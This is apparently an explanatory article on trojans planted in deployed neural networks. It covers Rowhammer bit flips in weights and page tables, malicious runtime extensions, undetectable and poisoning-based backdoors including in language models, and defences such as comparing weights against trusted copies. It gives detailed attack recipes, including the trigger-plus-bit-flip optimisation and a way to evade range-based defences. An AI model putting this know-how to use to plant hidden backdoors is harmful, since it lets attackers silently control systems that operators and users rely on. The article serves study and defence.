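# Trojans made by altering a deployed model's weights and supplying a trigger: threat models and defences

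## What is a trojan that needs both a trigger and altered weights?

A deployment-stage trojan is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a finished neural network by changing some of its stored numbers. The network works normally until it receives an input that contains a certain pattern, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one in a traffic-sign classifier. The researchers trained VGG-16, a widely used image network, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 colour photographs of signs in 43 classes. The trained network classified 90.85% of the test photographs correctly. The researchers then changed one bit of one stored number, which lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.16 percentage points, or about twenty pictures in a test set of roughly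 12,000. When they added their pattern to the photographs, the network gave the class they wanted 99.35% of the time, whatever sign the picture showed.

These figures are averages over five trials, with each of the 43 classes used in turn as the target. George Mason University (2025), where the team works, illustrated the danger with a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and drives through, but the experiment itself used image files, to which the researchers added the pattern digitally.

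The stored numbers are the network's weights. Each weight multiplies the signal on one connection between two units of the network, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers are right. Afterwards they normally stay fixed. For every input, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and reports the class with the highest score. The traffic-sign network compares 43 scores for each photograph, so an attacker who wants the answer "stop" has to push that score above the other 42. Parameter corruption is any unauthorised change to the stored weights, whether caused by software or a memory fault.

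The pattern in the input is the trigger. It is often hard to notice, and Li and colleagues tuned theirs to disturb the picture as little as possible. Two measurements describe how well trigger and altered weights work together:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, 99.35% in the traffic-sign case.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, about 90.7% after the change. Some papers call it test accuracy or benign accuracy.

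Neither figure means much alone. A broken network that labels every photograph "stop" has a 100% attack success rate for "stop", but anyone can see from its clean accuracy that it is broken.

*FlipVLA* (2026) applies the same two-part attack to vision-language-action models, which output a robot's movements rather than a class label. These models take camera images and a written instruction as input. The trigger is an object in the scene. After a small, fixed set of bits is changed, the robot departs from its intended behaviour when the object is present but largely keeps its performance when the object is absent.

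### The path of the weights

An attacker can change the weights at several points between training and the model's use, and the useful defences differ at each. When training ends, the weights are in the memory of the machines that trained the model. The developer saves them to a file, which may then be copied to a public repository, to a company's storage and on to the disk of the server that will run the model.

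When the service starts, it loads the file from storage into main memory, the DRAM chips that hold the data that running programs use. The operating system divides this memory into pages of fixed size. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, enough for 1,024 weights of 32 bits or 4,096 weights of 8 bits. A network with several million weights occupies thousands of pages, and other people's programs may be using the memory next to them.

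Many networks run on an accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) describes two arrangements. A discrete GPU has its own memory, and the host program copies the weights into it from main memory. An integrated GPU shares main memory with the CPU and can read the weights without copying them, which engineers call zero-copy. To do the arithmetic, the hardware loads weights into small, fast memories on the chip. *BARE-AI* (2026), a paper on making AI hardware resilient to flipped bits, includes both these on-chip memories and DRAM in its threat model.

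If someone alters the weights before the developer saves them, every later copy carries the alteration. Li and colleagues point out that a bit flipped in the final stage of training ends up permanently in the saved model. An altered file affects every machine that loads it. A fault in main memory affects the working copy on one machine, while the file on disk stays correct.

The timing of the fault also matters. If it strikes main memory after the host program has copied the weights to a discrete GPU, the GPU goes on computing with its own, unaltered copy. On a machine with shared memory there is no second copy, so the same fault affects the computation. Wang and colleagues go further and write that a model in a discrete GPU's memory preserves its integrity because that memory is physically isolated from an attacker on the host processor. Their own survey of earlier work weakens this claim,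 since it lists GPUHammer, an attack that targets discrete GPU memory directly.

The weights usually stay in memory for as long as the service runs, so a single change can affect every later answer. Roy and colleagues therefore consider their attack most relevant to long-lived services, where an attacker can prepare once and exploit the same loaded model over many requests.

### What one bit can do to a weight

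A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0, and its effect on the weight depends on the number format and the bit's position. *BARE-AI* lists 32-bit floating point, two 16-bit floating-point formats and 8-bit integers as the formats of deployed weights.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Its value is

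(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa),

where the mantissa is a fraction from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For 0.75 the sign bit is 0, the exponent bits are 01111110 (the number 126) and the mantissa is 0.5, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.5 = 0.75. If the lowest exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 01111111, or 127, and the value becomes 2^0 × 1.5 = 1.5. One bit has doubled the weight.

Engineers can save memory and time by quantising a network, which means converting its weights to a coarser format. They choose a step size for each layer and store every weight as a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. In two's complement, the usual encoding, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. If the top bit flips, it becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the step size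 so that a layer's largest weight equals 127 steps. On that scale, the flip changes a weight from about 4% of the layer's maximum to about −97% of it.

| Stored value | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 32-bit floating point | sign bit | −0.75 |
| 0.75, 32-bit floating point | second mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| 0.75, 32-bit floating point | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| 0.75, 32-bit floating point | highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10^38 |
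| 5, 8-bit integer | lowest bit | 4 |
| 5, 8-bit integer | highest bit | −123 |

Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer changes the weight by at most 128 steps. Floating point has no comparable limit, but a jump to 10^38 doesn't help an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because flipping the highest exponent bit makes the whole network malfunction, as Li and colleagues explain. Flipping a mantissa bit tends to change the weight too little. Weights in trained networks mostly lie between −1 and 1, so a weight of 1.5 is unusually large but not absurd, and some changes of that size barely affect a network's performance on ordinary inputs.

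### Rowhammer

Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows. A DRAM chip stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4, according to Roy and colleagues. Each time a program opens a row, the electrical disturbance makes the charge in adjacent rows leak a little faster. If the disturbance builds up faster than the refresh can restore the charge, some cells in those rows end up holding the wrong bit. The program never writes to those rows, so the rules that keep one program out of another's memory do not stop it. The program needs no special privileges, but it must run on the same machine as the victim's model.

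*BARE-AI* lists other causes of the same kind of damage: disturbances of the supply voltage or clock signal, electromagnetic pulses, lasers, and unintentional hardware faults. Lasers require special equipment and an opened chip, as Roy and colleagues note, whereas Rowhammer works entirely through software. An attacker with write access to the model file needs none of these techniques.

### Attacks that resemble it

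Rakin and colleagues, who presented *TBT* as the first method for planting a trojan in a network after deployment, sorted attacks by what the attacker corrupts. Some attacks corrupt the input, some corrupt the weights, and a trojan attack corrupts both. Roy and colleagues expressed this combination mathematically. Let f be the network, x an ordinary input, w the corrupted weights and δ the trigger. Without the trigger, f(x, w) = y, the correct label. With it, f(x + δ, w) = t*, the attacker's label. With the original weights restored, x + δ should give y again.

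The need for altered weights separates the trojan from an adversarial example, an input modified so that a model misclassifies it. An adversarial example works on the network as the developer left it, so even perfect protection of the weights does not stop it. George Mason University makes a different distinction, that earlier attacks typically tailored a patch to one image, while the new trigger works on any image. This is a weaker test, because some adversarial attacks also work across many inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has a category for attacks optimised for a whole set of inputs, and these leave the weights unchanged. An investigator can tell a trojan from an adversarial example by feeding the suspicious input to an unaltered copy of the model. An adversarial example made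 for that model still works there, but the trojan's trigger should mostly fail.

Bit-flip attacks that merely ruin accuracy fall outside this definition. They need no trigger, because the attacker wants the network to fail on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods that do this with a single bit flip. Such attacks are destructive, but a routine test on a few hundred labelled images will expose them. The same test will usually miss a trojan that lowers accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, and none of its images contain the trigger.

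Some weight attacks fit neither description. Li and colleagues mention one that makes the network misclassify one specific input without affecting the rest. *TFL* (2026) flips bits in a large language model to steer it towards false answers the attacker has specified, while limiting damage to its other abilities. In these attacks, the attacker's answer is tied to particular content. A trojan's trigger is more flexible because the attacker can add it to any input and choose the inputs later.

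Standard classifications do not yet have an obvious place for trojans that combine a trigger with changes to a deployed model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues list control over a model's parameters among the training-stage attacks, along with training-time backdoors, in which a model learns the hidden behaviour from poisoned data or a manipulated training process. Their deployment-stage attacks work through inputs and queries. Their glossary includes Rowhammer, but as a way to infer secrets held in memory. An organisation that bases its list of risks on this taxonomy would have to add changes to a running model's weights separately.

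### What must be protected, and when?

The attack fails if a defender can reliably block either the trigger or the change to the weights. Triggers are hard to block in many applications. For example, a classifier on a public road has to accept whatever its camera sees, including a sign that somebody has tampered with. Protecting the weights is more promising because they are fixed, the developer knows their correct values when training ends, and a defender can keep a trusted copy, meaning a stored version of the weights, or a short fingerprint (hash) of them, that there is good reason to believe is unaltered. However, the weights must stay correct from the end of training until the last computation that uses them, through every copy in between.

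How much of that path needs guarding depends on the attacker. According to George Mason University, the one-bit attack requires access to the model's exact weights and the ability to run code on the machine that hosts the model. An attacker who knows the architecture and exact weights is called a white-box attacker, and anyone can get this access to a model in a public repository by downloading the file. A co-located attacker runs a program on the same physical machine as the victim's model, as happens when a cloud provider places several customers on one server. This attacker may be able to reach the model's memory without being able to change the file. An attacker who can write to the file but not reach the memory can alter the weights before the model reaches the server.

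## How does altering a deployed model differ from poisoning its training?

An attacker who plants a backdoor during training influences the model's weights before the developer saves, tests and publishes them, while an attacker who inserts a deployment-stage trojan changes the weights afterwards. A user who only sends inputs to the model and reads its answers cannot tell the two apart.

The timing affects what the attacker needs. A data poisoner does not have to see the weights, but has to get enough manipulated examples into the training set. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a paper on malicious machine-learning software, estimates that conventional backdoors need 5% to 10% of the training examples, while real attackers typically control less than 0.1% of an open data source. An attacker who targets the deployed model needs no influence over the data, but has to reach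 the model's file or memory and usually has to know the exact weights.

| | Training-time backdoor | Deployment-stage trojan |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker touches | Training data, training code or the random numbers used in training | The stored weights, or the memory addresses that lead to them |
| When | Before the developer saves the official weights | After the developer saves them |
| What the attacker must know | Often nothing about the weights | Usually the architecture and exact weights, in some attacks only the architecture |
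| How long the change lasts | As long as anyone uses the model, in every copy | In memory, until the server reloads the model; in the file, until someone replaces the file |
| What traces remain | Poisoned examples or altered code, if the developer kept them | A difference from the official weights, and possibly signs of a break-in; a memory fault leaves the file unchanged |
| What the defender can compare against | No clean version of the same weights | A trusted copy of the official weights |

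### What a trusted copy can settle

Suppose a developer finishes training with weights w and keeps a trusted copy, and a server is later running weights w′. If w′ differs from w in even one bit, something has changed the model, and the developer can reload the correct weights. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or understand what the changed weight does. Comparing the weights would detect the single flipped bit in the traffic-sign classifier as easily as a replacement of the whole network.

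The copy has to match what the server is meant to run. If an engineer quantises the model for deployment, the developer needs a copy of the quantised weights, because nearly every stored number differs from the original. Each authorised update also requires a new copy. The test also flags harmless accidental faults, but reloading the model is the right response to those too.

Comparing the deployed weights with the released weights w does not reveal a training-time backdoor, because w already contains it. A match only confirms that the server is running what the developer released. The developer also cannot recover a clean model by subtracting the backdoor, because training without the poisoned examples would have produced different weights throughout the network, and nobody ran that training. The defender therefore has to judge w without a clean version for comparison, by examining the weights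 or testing how the model behaves.

### Why examining the weights can fail

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an expert with full access to a model's weights can be unable to find a backdoor by examining them. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but secretly keeps a key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount.

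In their formal version, an honest procedure called Train returns a classifier h that labels each input −1 or 1. A dishonest procedure called Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ together with a key. A third procedure, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether a classifier came from Train or from Backdoor. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the classifier's size. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only send inputs and read answers, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that can also read every weight.

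Their theorem on black-box detection assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that queries cannot expose. The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier and reads part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker can override the classifier's answer. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves as before.

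Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the original and the backdoored classifier disagree, even by querying both or reading the full description of the backdoored one. A defender with a trusted copy should therefore compare the weights, because the two models may give the same answers on every test input. A bit-by-bit comparison of the two files finds the difference immediately, since the altered model has to contain the signature checker.

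The black-box construction makes no attempt to hide the checker from a reader of the weights. For white-box detection, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of network, which computes

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here sgn takes the sign of the sum, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the input, entry by entry, by a list of random numbers gᵢ and adds the results. The learning method, Random Fourier Features, draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random part from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Moving an input along this direction shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer.

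The proof that no efficient detector can spot this holds under the following conditions:

- Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.
- The detector runs in polynomial time.
- The network has one hidden layer of cosines, and its training follows the Random Fourier Features method.
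- The attacker controls the random numbers. The training data and the rest of the algorithm can be entirely honest.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard building block, under a different hardness assumption. Neither proof covers the deep networks in most products, whose developers start from random weights and then adjust all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept for that reason. Unlike the signature backdoor, it also has the weakness that its trigger is the same addition to every input, so an observer who has seen one example can reuse it.

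The theorem concerns a client who never had a trusted copy of the network, so a trusted copy can still be useful. A difference between the delivered network's weights and those of another honestly trained network does not prove tampering, because honest training runs with different random numbers also produce different weights. The client would need the exact weights that this particular run should have produced. An honest developer who has those weights on file can detect a later alteration by checking whether the two sets of weights are equal, which is easy regardless of any assumption about lattices.

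Some training-time backdoors cannot be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attacks in which a hidden rule decides which inputs count as triggers, and that rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko argues that if training can teach the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training procedure. If so, the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

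Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the rule amounted to solving a hard lattice problem, both stayed at chance. The result is less useful in practice than it may seem, because the defender must first obtain labelled examples of triggers, and a defender who suspects nothing has none. It also does not cover tampering with the random numbers or changing the weights directly. Someone who finds an altered model on a server and has no trusted copy therefore cannot count on working out the trigger.

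A client who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can also fail. They convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every training objective. Training uses the gradient to adjust each weight, so further training changes nothing. However, a client would probably notice that training had no effect, and the researchers leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive ordinary training. They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the outputs. It neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

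### Replacing part of the stored model

The most direct way to alter a finished model's weights is to write to the model file or to the memory that holds it. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) considered malicious software on an ordinary user's device. Most earlier attacks had to run calculations on the victim's exact weights to choose which ones to change. The researchers point out that a script a user has been tricked into running can overwrite parts of a file, but is much less likely to be able to run those calculations.

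The attacker needs write access to the victim's model, knowledge of its architecture and a small number of unlabelled images similar to those it handles, but does not need to know its weight values. The attacker prepares a very small network that outputs a value near zero on ordinary images and a large value when the trigger is present. The attacker then replaces one narrow path through the victim's model with this network and connects its output to the score for the attacker's chosen class. Large networks usually have spare capacity, so losing one path does little damage.

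In a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replacing a path one channel wide gave a 100% attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. In a VGG network trained on the much larger ImageNet, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers made these changes in software. They also demonstrated the attack on systems in their laboratory and used physical objects as triggers.

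Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection. If a company fine-tunes a public architecture on private data and never releases the result, replacement weights prepared for that architecture will still fit. The same replacement can be used on many different models of that architecture, so Qi and colleagues warn of a computer virus that spreads backdoors. However, the attack overwrites a whole path of weights, so any comparison with a trusted copy will reveal it.

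### Malicious code on the machine

An attacker can also change the weights in the running program without altering the file on disk. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker can run code on the victim's system, with administrator rights if necessary, and knows the architecture and trained weights, for example from another unit of the same product. The malicious program finds the weights in memory and overwrites some of them.

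An attacker with such rights could do plenty of damage without touching a neural network, but Costales and colleagues see two advantages in attacking the weights. First, faulty malicious code often crashes a system and reveals the intrusion, whereas changing weights does not cause that kind of crash. Second, an investigator can eventually work out what malicious code was meant to do, but may never learn the purpose of a few altered weights. This second advantage depends on the investigator having only the altered model, because someone with the original weights can restore them without understanding the attack.

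The researchers tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier, a malicious-PDF detector, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a network that predicts steering angles. The models range from 0.43 to 183.52 megabytes. Sending a whole replacement network to the victim's machine could alert a system that monitors network traffic, so the researchers looked for small sets of changes. They report that a few small patches were enough to create the trojan, even with limited access to training data. They counted a patch as "effective" if it succeeded on at least 90% of triggered inputs and reduced clean accuracy by no more than five percentage points. That threshold is fairly generous, because a five-point loss could show up in routine testing.

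Marking the memory as read-only would block the basic version of this attack. However, the program has to write the weights into memory before the protection takes effect, and the attacker can alter them then. An attacker who can run code inside the serving program can also switch the protection off. An attacker with administrator access may also be able to tamper with a program that checks the weights if it runs on the same machine.

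Rahaman and colleagues describe malicious code that arrives through a software library and needs only ordinary user privileges. Machine-learning runtimes, the programs that run a model's calculations, accept extensions from other companies to support many kinds of hardware. An extension can read and change the numbers passing through the model. The attacker publishes a useful-looking package, or compromises an existing one, and waits for developers to install it.

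Their main attacks act on training. In one, the extension recognises marked poisoned examples and strengthens their effect on the weights. A single poisoned example was then enough to give an attack success rate above 97% on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a third image dataset. The other main attack leaks the training settings through the released model's weights or answers. An additional attack works on models that are already deployed, where the extension changes the answer by changing the logits.

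*(A)iSpy* covers attacks on both training and serving, but it is not mainly about deployment-stage trojans as defined here. The attack on training produces a training-time backdoor, which the developer saves with the model. The attack on serving can change the model's answers without altering its weights, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not reveal the attack.

Signing the software package does not solve the problem either, because a signature confirms where the package came from but not what it will do to the model's numbers. Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on their code, and none flagged it. The researchers attribute this to a lack of public detection rules for such attacks, so better rules could improve detection. For now, a defender who has checked the weights still has to decide which extensions to trust.

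### Faults in the weights and in the page table

A co-located attacker who uses Rowhammer needs no write access to the file or the model's memory, but most of these attacks, including the one-bit attack on the traffic-sign classifier, assume that the attacker knows the exact weights. The one-bit attack's high success rate measures how the altered network behaves once the right bit has flipped. It does not measure how often an attacker can flip that bit on a real machine.

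Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TROJ*, proposed a fault that leaves the weights in memory unchanged. Programs locate their data by virtual addresses, which the operating system translates into physical ones using a page table. Each entry in the table includes a page frame number, which identifies a physical page. If a bit in that number flips, the same virtual address leads to a different physical page, and the model reads that page's contents instead of the weights on the original page.

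*Deep-TROJ* replaces weights with other weights from the same model, so the attacker has to find existing blocks that serve the purpose and cannot choose new values freely. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and some training data, and can flip chosen bits in the page table. Ahmed and colleagues allowed five changed addresses and tested fifteen network designs. On nine ImageNet models, the attack success rate was between 99.52% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.63 percentage points. On smaller image datasets, the success rate ranged from 92.19% to 99.65%. The trigger was a square covering more than a tenth of the picture, so a person looking at the image would almost certainly notice it.

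These figures may not apply to a real server. The researchers rely on earlier work for evidence that an attacker can flip the right bits in a page table. They also assume that each address points to a block of 128 weights, each stored as an 8-bit integer. An ordinary 4-kilobyte page holds 32 times as many, and changing a page frame number would replace all of them at once. Finding a substitute for a whole page that creates the trojan without other damage may be harder. The experiments show what swapping small blocks of weights does, but not whether an attacker could make such precise swaps through page tables.

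The idea still matters for designing a check. A defender who inspects the physical memory where the original weights are stored will see nothing wrong. The check has to read the weights through the same addresses the model uses, so that it receives the same substituted data.

Ahmed and colleagues write that their attack gets past existing defences. Three of the four defences they compare act during training, before this attack begins, and the researchers mark them as not applicable. The fourth, CLP, analyses the weights for signs of a backdoor. It reduced the attack success rate to 4.62%, but clean accuracy also fell to 30.08%, which would make the model useless. The researchers add that a defender would have to repeat the analysis for as long as the model is in use, with considerable overhead. None of the four compares the running weights with a trusted copy, so the claim applies to defences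 that look for backdoors without a reference, which is the harder task.

### What disappears when the model is reloaded

A memory fault damages only the working copy of the weights, and the serving program normally has no reason to write that copy back to the file, so reloading the model restores the correct weights. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2024) say a main limitation of fault attacks on deployed models is that the trojan does not survive a reload or carry over when the model is moved to another machine. If the attacker changes the file instead, every reload brings back the altered weights.

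| Where the attacker makes the change | Effect of loading the model again | Comparison that reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The altered weights return | File with trusted copy |
| Weights in memory | Correct weights replace the altered ones | Running weights with trusted copy |
| Page table | New entries normally lead to the correct weights | Weights as the model reads them with trusted copy |
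| Runtime extension that edits the model's answers | The attack resumes with the extension | Answers with those of a clean installation; the weights match |
| Training run | The backdoor returns with the official weights | None, because the trusted copy contains it |

The model has to be reloaded from storage. Operating systems often keep recently used files in spare memory to save time, and if the fault is in that cached copy, restarting the program may load the same damaged data again. Reloading also doesn't stop an attacker who still has a program on the machine from repeating the attack, and a single check at start-up will not detect a change made an hour later.

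These short-lived changes are hard to investigate because an automatic restart may remove the only evidence before anyone examines a suspicious decision. After the restart, both the file on disk and the newly loaded weights will match the trusted copy. An operator who suspects a trojan should save the weights from memory before restarting the service, to have a record of what changed.

### Faults that training makes permanent

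A temporary fault can have a lasting effect, as a backdoor does, if it occurs during training. The training program regularly updates the weights and eventually saves them, so a fault that influences those updates can affect the official file long after the damaged memory has been overwritten.

Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), studied an attack of this kind that targets feature maps, the intermediate results a network computes from each image. The attacker never changes a stored weight directly, but flips bits in the feature maps of images from one class during training. The network learns to associate the resulting disturbance with that class. Once the model is deployed, the attacker sends it a limited number of queries to find an input pattern with a similar effect, and uses this pattern as the trigger.

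Across five combinations of network and image dataset, the attack success rate averaged 99.98%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.60 percentage points. Most of that loss came from SqueezeNet, a very small network, which lost 2.8 points. When the researchers searched for a trigger in a network trained without faults, the success rate stayed below 25%, so the faults had created the weakness that the search exploited.

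The attacker in this scenario does not need the training data and knows only part of the architecture. The data can be clean and the training code correct. But the researchers modelled the Rowhammer faults and did not carry out the complete attack on a victim's machine. They also assume that the attacker can hit the feature maps of one particular class, which is a demanding assumption when the attacker does not control the order in which the program processes the images.

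*DeepVenom* moved the attack to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new task, and carried it out on real computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory. The victim starts with a clean public model and uses clean data. The attacker runs an unprivileged program on the same machine, knows the public model and the task, and has about 5% of the victim's data. The attacker does not know the weights during fine-tuning because they change with every update.

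This uncertainty defeats attacks designed for finished models. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues adapted two of them, including *TBT*, to the fine-tuning scenario. Only 51% to 60% of the intended bit flips took effect, because many of the target bits no longer had the expected value. On a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, the attack success rate was about 2% or less. *DeepVenom* instead looks for changes that work on several models the attacker has fine-tuned independently. It repeats the faults as training continues, because the victim's ordinary training would otherwise gradually weaken the backdoor.

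Across five combinations of model and task, the attack needed between 11 and 49 bit flips. The average attack success rate was 97.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Additional fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate by only 1.3% in the two cases the researchers tested. The attack was less reliable when the victim's training settings differed from the attacker's. In the worst case, a ResNet18 network that reads house numbers, the success rate fell from 95.8% to 58.0%. The researchers tested the attack on a graphics processor's memory by changing the bits in software, without causing actual memory faults.

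The trigger's own contribution varied widely between networks. On the vision transformer, the trigger without the bit flips succeeded 1.5% of the time, so almost the whole effect came from the altered weights. On ResNet50, a network for satellite images, the trigger alone succeeded 58.6% of the time, so the full attack's 99.8% success rate overstates how much the bit flips added.

A developer in this position has a trusted copy of the public model from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, and in these experiments it changed all of them, so comparing the finished model with the trusted copy will show differences everywhere and cannot identify which ones the attacker caused. If the developer stores the finished model as the new trusted copy, the backdoored weights will pass every later check.

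The original model can still serve as a rough guide, because fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly. Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues tried a defence that stops any weight from leaving the range found in the same layer of the original model. The average attack success rate on two networks fell to 39.7%. They then tested an adaptive attacker who keeps all changes within that range. The success rate rose back above 91%, though the attacker needed about three times as many bit flips (52 instead of 19 on one network, and 46 instead of 15 on the other).

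A stricter approach is to check the training run itself. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods by which a trainer can prove that the final weights follow from the agreed algorithm, data and random numbers. In principle, such a proof should also fail after a fault attack, because weights altered by a bit flip during training would no longer follow from those inputs. These methods still require considerably more computation than the training they verify. Developers can take a simpler precaution by fine-tuning on a machine that they do not share with strangers, since *DeepVenom*'s attacker needs to be on the same hardware.

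## How do the trigger and the altered weights work together?

To build a deployment-stage trojan, an attacker has to find a trigger and a set of weight changes that together give a high attack success rate without lowering clean accuracy. Every extra bit flip makes the attack harder to carry out, so the attacker also wants to change as few bits as possible. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, combined these aims in one optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the trigger δ and the altered weights w′ that minimise

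Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w′), yᵢ) + γ · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ, w′), t*),

while changing at most k bits of the original weights w and keeping δ faint.

The xᵢ are a small set of ordinary images that the attacker holds, the yᵢ are their correct labels, and t* is the class the attacker wants. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Bai and colleagues use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the desired class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

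The sum on the left covers clean inputs and is low when the altered network still labels them correctly. The sum on the right covers the same images with the trigger added and is low when the network assigns them to t*, whatever they show. The factor γ sets how important it is to the attacker that the trigger works, relative to preserving clean accuracy.

The limit k applies to the Hamming distance between w and w′, which is the number of bits in which they differ. This distance has little to do with how much a weight's value changes. Changing an 8-bit weight from 5 to −123 takes one flip, as the first section showed, but changing it from 5 to −6 takes eight, because 11111010 differs from 00000101 in every position.

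Removing either part changes the attacker's problem. With k = 0, the weights stay the same, and the attacker is looking for an ordinary adversarial example that works on many images. Without a trigger, the two sums require different labels for the same images, so no choice of weights can make both low.

### One feature and one weight

A classifier's last layer receives a list of features from the layer before it. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products to get the class's score. Li and colleagues use a single feature and a single weight to illustrate OneFlip, their one-bit attack on the traffic-sign classifier. The feature is 0.1 on an ordinary picture, and its weight for the target class is 0.75. The bit flip raises the weight to 1.5, and the trigger raises the feature to 10.

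Suppose that the product of this feature and this weight is the target class's whole score, and that the strongest rival class scores 12.

| What the attacker has done | Feature | Weight | Target class's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | Rival |
| Flipped the bit | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | Rival |
| Added the trigger | 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | Rival |
| Both | 10 | 1.5 | 15 | Target |

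The flip doubles the weight, but this adds only 0.075 to the score on an ordinary picture because the feature is close to zero. The altered network can therefore keep its clean accuracy. The trigger has a much larger effect but still leaves the target class 4.5 points short.

The algebra shows where the missing points come from. If a is the feature, u is the weight, and Δa and Δu are the changes the attacker makes to them, then

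(a + Δa)(u + Δu) = au + aΔu + uΔa + ΔaΔu = 0.075 + 0.075 + 7.425 + 7.425 = 15.

The first three terms add up to only 7.575. The last term, ΔaΔu, is zero unless both changes are present, and it raises the target class's score above the rival's.

The example leaves out that the same feature also feeds the other classes, so the trigger raises some of their scores too. If the rival's weight for this feature is 0.2, its score rises from 12 to almost 14 and the target still wins, but at 0.4 the rival reaches almost 16 and the attack fails. Li and colleagues therefore need the altered weight to be clearly larger than the feature's other weights.

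They also considered the opposite arrangement, a weight of 10 and a feature of 1.5, which gives the same score of 15. This would raise only the target class's score and allow a weaker trigger. But flipping one bit usually can't produce a weight of 10. In a 32-bit weight of ordinary size, a flip gives either a value below 2 or an enormous one that ruins the network. The trigger therefore has to produce a large feature value instead.

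A network can stay accurate on clean inputs after this kind of change because it has more weights than it needs. Li and colleagues replaced one last-layer weight of a ResNet-18 image classifier at a time with values from 1 to 40, and raised the matching feature to imitate a trigger. For many weights, a value between 1 and 30 made the network assign most test images to the target class and barely lowered clean accuracy. A value of 40 had both effects for far fewer weights.

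### Choosing both parts together

An attacker could choose a trigger first, such as a white square in the corner of the picture, and then look for bits to flip. But the square might raise the useful feature to only 0.5. Doubling the weight would then add 0.375 to the target's score instead of 7.5, and the attacker would need twenty such flips to gain as much. Li and colleagues make the same objection, that a trigger chosen in advance may not activate the altered weight at all.

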